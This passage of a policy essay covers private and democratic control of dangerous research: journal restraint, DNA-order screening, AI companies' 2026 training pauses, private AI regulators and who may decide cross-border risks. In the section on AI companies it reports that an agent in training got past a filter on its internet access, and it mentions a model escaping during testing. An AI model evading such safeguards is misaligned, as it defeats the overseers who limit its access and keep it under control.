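Journals can refuse to publish a dangerous method. In December 2011 an advisory board acting on behalf of the American government asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave key details out of Kawaoka's and Fouchier's papers. The journals held the papers back while officials argued. The board withdrew its request in March 2012, and by the end of June both papers had appeared in full. The legal restriction in this case came from the Dutch government, which required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he could publish.

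A journal refuses to publish a paper only after the experiment is done, and the scientist can still put the results online. The prospect of refusal may discourage people who want recognition, but it has little effect on a weapons laboratory. The American policy of July 2026 only suggests that editors consider a stricter review than usual.

Funders can act earlier, by refusing to pay before anyone has made anything dangerous. They can also decide which dangers receive attention. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes traces some of the concern about mirror life to Open Philanthropy, an American foundation. Someone on its biosecurity staff suggested looking into the risk, and in 2019 the foundation began funding work on biosecurity by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, later one of the 38. It's hard to object to the result, but no voter asked for that research, and a foundation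 with worse judgement would have had the same freedom.

Private funders have little control over research abroad unless the scientists need their money. A laboratory that relies on its own government or a wealthy company can ignore them. American stem-cell researchers similarly avoided the conditions on federal grants by replacing the grants with donations.

### Companies that make DNA

A scientist who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually orders the DNA from one of a few specialist companies. The company can compare the order with a database of dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. They can refuse to supply it, which may stop the experiment before it starts.

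The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which several of these companies founded in 2009, requires its members to screen orders and customers. It says its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity to make genes. One founding member, GenScript, manufactures in Nanjing, so the consortium's rules have applied inside China without a treaty.

The 80 per cent figure is the consortium's own estimate, which it has used for many years while the market has changed. The estimate also applies to long pieces of DNA. Many more companies sell short strands, which a skilled biologist can join together, and some laboratories have machines that print DNA on site.

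Screening can also fail. In a test approved by the FBI, Esvelt and two colleagues at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied them. A real attacker would still have to assemble the fragments into a working virus, which takes considerable skill. But the test suggests that the share of companies that screen is a poor measure of protection.

One clear advantage of private screening is speed. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software no longer recognised them. They warned the software's developers privately, and companies in several countries installed a fix before the researchers published the problem in 2025. A legislature would have struggled to act as quickly or to keep the flaw secret in the meantime.

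Most screening of DNA orders remains voluntary. In 2024 the American government decided that scientists with federal funding should buy only from suppliers that screen. The rule would have left other customers free to buy from anyone. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain has published voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025. Patrick and Barton include stricter safeguards on DNA orders among their priorities for governments.

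Without such a duty, a company that pays staff to examine suspicious orders and turns some customers away may lose business to a less careful competitor, which also saves the cost of checking. Free screening software reduces that cost but does not remove the incentive to skip the checks.

Suppliers could also help prevent mirror life. Slides from a National Academies workshop suggest monitoring who buys short strands of mirror DNA or RNA. This might work better than screening for viruses, since mirror strands have far fewer buyers.

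### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the company's first pause, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face described earlier and affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. In September, OpenAI announced a wider halt after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic describes its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

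| Step in 2026 | What the companies undertook | Who could hold them to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pause | Several weeks without its riskier training environments; no hacking tests by outside partners | Nobody outside Anthropic |
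| OpenAI's September pause | No other training, testing or running with tools for its most capable models until it trusted its new safeguards | Nobody outside OpenAI, which judges the safeguards itself |
| Pledges on outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company | The evaluators, if their contracts let them report freely |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No court or regulator can enforce the accord itself |

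The pauses show that a company can stop faster than any legislature could force it to. The companies also gave something up by pausing, so the pauses were more than public relations. But each company decided what to stop, for how long and when it was safe to resume, and its rivals could carry on. Both companies paused mainly to fix failures in their own security, which is different from agreeing to stop because a model has become too capable.

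Such commitments may not last, because the competition that makes them necessary also gives companies a reason to abandon them. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

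On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed a wider slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He would first place independent evaluators inside AI companies, then have companies coordinate how fast they advance, and finally have governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, also endorsed the essay, but his endorsement does not commit that company to any of the steps.

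The second step may need a government's help. American competition law punishes cartels, and competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like one. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that even sharing safety information could expose companies to an antitrust investigation. Congress could grant an exemption, or officials could promise not to prosecute. The third step depends on governments by definition, so an AI company can complete only the first step on its own.

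On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that publicly claimed to follow it but did not might still face a complaint for deceiving customers, but this would be an indirect way to enforce a safety rule and would depend on officials being willing to bring the case.

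No Chinese developer signed the accord, and it does not require anyone to slow down. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedures in training a system that most voters would want to forbid.

### Private regulators for frontier AI

Ball, an American policy researcher, proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private regulators. Each regulator would publish safety and security standards and annually audit the AI developers that join it. Developers could choose which regulator to join, or join none.

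Developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. They would lose it if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The commission could also withdraw a regulator's licence, which would remove the protection from all that regulator's clients at once. Ball hopes this would stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, since each could lose its protection if another client's model caused a disaster.

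He argues that private organisations can keep up with new technology better than a government agency because they could pay higher salaries, use AI in their own work and try different methods. He also claims that they operate across borders more easily than governments, which would make them the best basis for international cooperation later. He gives no evidence for this.

Private rules cross borders when somebody abroad demands proof of compliance, as happens in shipping. Since the eighteenth century, private classification societies have inspected ships and certified that they are sound. They work in ports all over the world, including in autocracies, because insurers and port authorities ask for their certificates.

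Ball's incentive would be less effective abroad, because protection from American lawsuits is worth little to a Chinese developer with few American customers. A private auditor, like a foreign official, would also need the Chinese government's consent to inspect a data centre in Guizhou. If large customers around the world refused to buy uncertified AI, the system might spread further, though still not to secret or military projects.

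Letting companies choose their inspectors has also proved dangerous in shipping. In 1999 the oil tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany while holding a valid certificate from an Italian classification society. French courts later found the society partly responsible, and the EU tightened its rules on such inspectors. Ball accepts that private AI regulators would need staff from the industry, some with money invested in it. He suggests making these staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and limiting how many of them the regulators hire.

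The threat to withdraw a licence may be too severe to work. A commission that withdrew the licence would punish careful developers along with the careless one, and might expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once, so it would probably hesitate. The proposal also keeps developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as one that escapes during testing. That seems right, but it means joining would give developers no legal protection in the cases closest to a loss of control.

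### Private control without voters

Some of these arrangements have less democratic legitimacy than others. A legislature would create Ball's commission and could abolish it. Nobody elected Berg, the 38 critics of mirror life or the executives who paused their training runs. Scientists hardly need a mandate to refuse to do an experiment themselves, since they are free to work on something else. A mandate matters more when a few suppliers or funders can stop everyone else's work, or when companies decide that a risk to the public is acceptable.

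People who restrain research often benefit from it. The flu researchers who called the pause also decided when it had achieved its purpose. AI executives judge their own companies' safeguards while investors wait for the next model. Critics of mirror life had less of a conflict of interest, and some gave up a research goal of their own, which makes their warning more credible.

Voluntary restraint is weakest where one defector is enough to defeat it, as in the earlier example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet. If 100 laboratories could build a mirror bacterium and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of ignoring the norm, at least one would probably go ahead.

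Defenders of self-regulation reply that a professional norm can come first and law can follow. In the classic example, recombinant DNA, the Cambridge ordinance came less than three years after Berg's letter. Mirror life may be following the same path. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned funding for it 19 months after the scientists' warning. President Trump had ordered the policy in May 2025, and it arrived more than ten months late.

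The policy reaches a little beyond federal grants, because a university that receives federal life-science money must also look for dangerous gain-of-function research that others pay for and report it every year. But by the policy's own account, only a statute could stop such work at every American institution. Vogel's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes an October 2025 meeting on mirror life in Washington, where scientists began talking to congressional staff, who could help write such a statute.

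But voluntary controls don't always lead to law. DNA companies began screening together in 2009, and most governments still do not require it. A working voluntary system can delay legislation by making the problem look solved. Congress could base a law on the White House accord and make its audits compulsory, or opponents of the Sanders and Casar bill could cite the accord as a reason not to legislate.

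## Who is entitled to decide on a risk that crosses borders

Even if a national vote could control dangerous research everywhere, it might exclude people who are entitled to decide. An escaped virus could kill foreigners, who have no vote in the country where the laboratory stands. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) gives a deliberately crude example. The US government plans a nuclear test whose fallout will kill several people, and holds a referendum on where to carry it out. In Nevada the victims would be Americans, but at the southern border the wind would carry the fallout to Mexico. American voters choose the border. If democracy only means that a state's citizens decide, this choice is democratic, even though the Mexicans who will die had no vote.

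### The boundary problem

A vote requires a list of voters. People who disagree about who belongs on the list cannot settle it by voting, because they would first have to agree on who may take part in that vote, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan described this regress, known as the boundary problem, in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory cannot determine who the people are. Robert Dahl had complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers almost totally neglected the question.

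A referendum on Northern Ireland's future could include the voters of Northern Ireland, of the whole United Kingdom, or of the Irish Republic as well. Each electorate might give a different answer, and committed democrats could defend choosing any of these electorates.

Arrhenius thinks Whelan gave up too soon. He argues that whom a decision affects depends on its consequences and on which interests count, whatever the majority believes, so nobody has to vote on who is affected. He treats including affected people as an ideal for judging real procedures, so it does not matter that nobody could draw up a new electoral roll for every decision.

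This answers the logical puzzle, but in practice somebody still has to decide who counts as affected before anyone can vote. A virologist who thinks an escape is nearly impossible might count only the laboratory's staff, while her critics would count the whole world.

### One laboratory and everyone it affects

Suppose a democracy of 10 million people plans a laboratory that will make bird flu more transmissible. The laboratory would be in a border town of 50,000 people, which would get most of the jobs. The state just across the border has 40 million people and holds no elections. An escaped virus would probably reach the town first, then both countries, and perhaps the world.

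Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law. Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, though he noticed it had odd consequences. For example, a Latin American friend told him, half seriously, that his own people should vote in American elections.

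Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues for a very broad electorate. Including only the people a decision actually affects would be circular, because the correct electorate would depend on the result. A laboratory may endanger millions of people abroad if voters approve it, but none if they reject it. Goodin would therefore include everyone likely to be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He accepts that this leads to a single worldwide electorate voting on everything, though he doubts that such a democracy is politically possible, or even desirable in the world as it is.

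The town would have no extra say in that electorate. Some theorists would give heavier votes to people with more at stake, an idea Angell and Huseby examine in *The All Affected Principle*. But even if only the two countries voted, each townsperson's vote would have to count about 1,000 times as much as anyone else's for the town to outweigh the rest.

Purely local questions need local electorates, even if people with nothing at stake vote at random, as Goodin expects. He sees no harm in including them because he expects their votes to cancel out, but this is true only on average. If five billion indifferent people vote by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of about 70,000 votes. Suppose 24,000 of the town's 40,000 voters prefer one site for the laboratory's car park. Their majority of 8,000 would prevail only about 55 per cent of the time.

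In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) would count only the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the authority and capacity to take. This would keep most foreigners out of a vote on schools, but it would make less difference to the laboratory vote, because a pandemic is a foreseeable result of an escape.

No version can give a vote to people who do not exist yet, though they could suffer most from a mistake in embryo editing. Goodin considers appointing guardians to represent them, as courts do for children, but he thinks this works only where someone both understands the absent person's interests and can be trusted to put them first.

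### Only those subject to the law

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which a state owes a say only to the people its laws bind or coerce. The principle is based on personal autonomy. Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that people who must obey a government risk domination by it, and that a vote gives them some protection. The laboratory's licence would bind scientists and builders in the democracy. It would endanger the neighbours without requiring them to do anything, so under this principle they would have no claim to vote on it.

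Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that this principle does not keep electorates within national borders, although its supporters often expect it to. In his view, a border guard who turns back a foreigner coerces her, so the state owes her a say in its border policy. He concludes that a state may control its borders on its own only if democratic institutions open to foreigners have given it that power. A reply, *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, argues that a state owes such a say only to people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely.

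Abizadeh's argument has strange results when applied to the laboratory. If the virus escaped and the democracy closed its border, the neighbours could claim a say in the closure but not in the laboratory that made the closure necessary. A Malaysian company bound by American export rules would have a stronger claim to a say than a Malaysian whom a virus from an American laboratory could kill.

Abizadeh tries to do without the all-affected principle but does not reject it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle must be supplemented with the all-affected one. That seems right for dangerous research, which can kill people without subjecting them to any commands.

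### Miller's defence of national publics

Miller rejects the idea that having interests at stake entitles someone to a vote. Job candidates have a strong interest in who gets the job, but that entitles them to fair consideration, not a seat on the selection committee. The laboratory's neighbours could likewise demand that the democracy take their safety into account, and perhaps that it hear them directly.

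Miller also thinks voting works best in a stable group that makes many decisions together. The losers of one vote can expect to win others, and people who feel some solidarity have a reason to compromise. An electorate assembled to vote on a single laboratory would lack both advantages. The town isn't automatically entitled to make the final decision either. Miller sees nothing obviously undemocratic in Oxford's city council controlling rubbish collection but not health services.

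| View | Who may permit the laboratory | Whether the town has a veto | What the neighbours can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-affected principle (Goodin) | A majority of the world's voters | No | A vote each |
| All-subjected principle | The democracy's voters | Only if national law grants one | No vote on the laboratory; a say in border closures, if Abizadeh is right |
| National publics (Miller) | The democracy's voters, or the two states by agreement | Only if national law grants one | Fair consideration and perhaps a hearing; a veto only if an agreement gives their government one |

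The weakness of fair consideration is that the neighbours cannot punish anyone who fails to give it. The voters in Arrhenius's example could say they had considered the Mexicans and chosen the border anyway.

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, comes close to Miller's position. A government that plans a project such as a nuclear power station must notify any member state the project could seriously harm and let that state's public comment, but the state gets no veto. Belarus, a closed autocracy, built a nuclear plant about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, despite Lithuania's objections. In 2019 the convention's members found that Belarus had broken the rules when it chose the site, but the plant started up the next year. The convention's list of projects does not include pathogen laboratories.

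Miller also allows for moving a decision to a higher level. He thinks rules negotiated between states can be legitimate without direct democratic control. For the laboratory, such rules look more practical than a joint referendum, but an unelected government would then negotiate on behalf of the 40 million neighbours.

### Whether an unelected government can consent

An autocratic government can legally consent to a risk on its people's behalf, just as it can sign a treaty. Whether its consent should count morally is less clear. Abizadeh distinguishes laws that someone could justify to everyone from laws that people have actually helped to make. An enlightened autocrat's decrees might meet the first standard but not the second. If he accepted the risk from a neighbouring country's laboratory in return for free vaccines, his people might be better off, but they would not have agreed to it.

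The toxic-waste trade shows the danger of relying on rulers' consent. In 1988 foreign companies offered Guinea-Bissau, then a one-party state, about $600 million, several times the country's annual income, to take 15 million tonnes of industrial waste. The government backed out after an outcry. The Basel Convention of 1989 allowed such exports if the importing government consented in writing. Many African governments thought this was too weak, and in 1991 they drew up their own treaty, which bans hazardous waste imports into Africa.

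A ruler's refusal should probably carry more weight than his permission, because permission exposes his people to the risk while he may keep the payment. Refusal exposes them to no new risk, although they may lose the benefits of the research. But an absolute veto would let him block useful research, or trade his approval for something unrelated. A reasonable compromise would require his consent but not treat it as sufficient. The democracy could also publish its safety data in the neighbour's language and promise to pay compensation directly to anyone harmed.

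### A right not to be endangered

Elected governments also consent for people who voted against them. If everyone has a right not to be put in serious danger, a majority cannot make the laboratory acceptable just by outvoting the people at risk. Goodin likewise suggests that even a democracy may not take people's lives, liberty or property without due process. In *Defining the demos*, Saunders (2012) extends a similar idea to foreigners, arguing that any group may run its own affairs but should not harm outsiders, and that it needs to widen the vote only if it cannot avoid harming them.

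A strict right against all danger would forbid driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a weaker test, that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but they all gain from the roads. The laboratory might pass this test if the neighbours received its vaccines and both countries followed the same safety rules. An AI project meant to give one country permanent dominance could hardly pass it.

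Individual rights also protect people poorly against rare catastrophes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. In a world of 8 billion, each person's yearly risk of dying from it would be one in 8 million, far below the risk from traffic. It is hard to say that so small a risk violates anyone's rights, yet the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Regulators of chemical plants in some countries therefore also consider how many people a single accident could kill. A limit based on that number would protect the neighbours better than individual rights would.

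Another possibility is to compensate the outsiders a decision harms. According to a reader's summary of Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2021), Goodin falls back on compensation required by international law because a worldwide electorate is out of reach. The Soviet Union, whose government was unelected, set a precedent when it paid Canada C$3 million after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978. But no laboratory could pay for a pandemic. The bioethicist Alta Charo told Undark that insurers can stop research by refusing to cover it, though she suspects nobody has yet figured out how insurance would work for the most extreme risks.

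### Citizens' assemblies across borders

If no existing electorate is the right one, organisers could instead convene a citizens' assembly from a sample of the people at risk. In such assemblies, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Pamuk, the Oxford theorist, told Undark that everyone affected should have a part in decisions on risky research. But she would hold assemblies at the national level even for experiments with consequences for the whole planet, which would exclude affected people in other countries.

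In *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed a worldwide assembly. Displacement was one of their concerns. Members would meet for a week or more, hear experts and advocates, talk in small facilitated groups, and then write a report together. An advisory committee of experts and interest groups would check that the information was balanced. The assembly might start with whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing.

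National assemblies were to meet before the worldwide one. The University of Canberra's *DNA altering technology* reported in 2020 that events in the United States, Britain, Australia and China were planned and fully funded. An Australian jury met in 2021 and a British one in 2022, but it is unclear whether the Chinese event took place, and the worldwide assembly does not seem to have met. The British jury's 21 members had personal experience of genetic conditions. Most wanted the government to consider legalising embryo editing for serious conditions, but Parliament did not change the law in response.

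Choosing such a jury gives up the claim to represent the public. Dryzek (2025), in *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, nevertheless recommends recruiting some people with a personal stake and including more people with unusual views. He argues that random selection alone does not guarantee a representative discussion.

The Global Assembly on climate met online in late 2021. Its organisers picked 100 places at random, giving populous areas a better chance. Local groups found several candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and attitudes to climate change. They came from 49 countries, including China. Their declaration called on governments to enforce the Paris climate agreement and make severe environmental destruction a crime. Members presented an early version at the UN climate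 conference in Glasgow, but they had no formal role there, and no government had promised to act on their proposals.

Cross-border deliberations on AI have so far been about narrower questions. In 2023 Meta paid for a forum, designed with Stanford researchers, in which about 1,500 people in four democracies (Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States) discussed chatbots. Most accepted chatbots that behave like humans, provided users know they are talking to a machine. A forum on AI agents the following year included people in Saudi Arabia and Turkey, but not China. Both forums advised a company, and neither was about whether anyone should build superintelligence.

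Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, about 11,000 people answered an online consultation. Anyone could take part, so the answers do not represent the world's population. The summit's final statement, which China signed but the United States and Britain did not, set no limits on research.

### What people in China and in democracies think

Surveys can reach far more people than assemblies can. In a 2019 poll covering 142 countries for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, 9 per cent of Chinese respondents expected AI to do mostly harm over the next 20 years, compared with 47 per cent in North America. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of respondents in China said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

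A worldwide vote might therefore be more favorable to AI research than an American one. But these questions were about AI in general, so they don't show whether Chinese respondents would support banning superintelligence at least until someone proves it safe, as most Americans in the 2025 poll did. Ipsos also warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population.

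Chinese respondents may also hide their views. Carter, Carter and Schick tested this with a list experiment in a study published in 2024. Each person received a list of statements and reported how many were true for them, but not which ones. Half the lists included an extra, sensitive statement, and the researchers estimated the share of people who agreed with it from the difference between the two groups' averages. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party, but the list method put support at 50 to 70 per cent.

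Expressing an opinion about AI is less dangerous than expressing one about the party, so the distortion is probably smaller. But the government promotes AI, and people who rarely hear public criticism of a technology may sincerely think well of it, which a secret ballot would not correct for.

### Power, agendas and free speech

Critics object that a global assembly has no power. National assemblies have had influence when a government committed itself in advance. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, and a referendum approved the change in 2018. But a promise may not be enough. President Macron promised to pass on the French climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them. A global assembly on dangerous research would need similar promises from the countries with the laboratories, and Chinese citizens could not vote out their government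 if it broke its promise.

Organisers can also influence the result through their choice of question. An assembly that discusses principles for regulating genome editing may never consider a permanent ban. The *Scientific American* opinion article *Should We Alter the Human Genome?* makes this complaint about a scientific commission that studied how to introduce embryo editing when the public had not yet agreed to it. One remedy is to let members rewrite the question. Another is Pamuk's "science court", in which experts with opposing views argue before a jury of citizens, so that no single organiser controls the evidence.

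Free speech is harder to guarantee. A member in a closed autocracy may fear punishment for criticising a state laboratory, and the government may influence who is recruited. Organisers could hide members' names and use secret ballots, but outsiders would then find it harder to check that the members were independent. An assembly of 100 would also be too small to measure whether the Chinese public consented. If its members matched the world's population, about 17 would come from China, and even a perfectly random and honest sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. The assembly could still reveal arguments that a national debate had missed.
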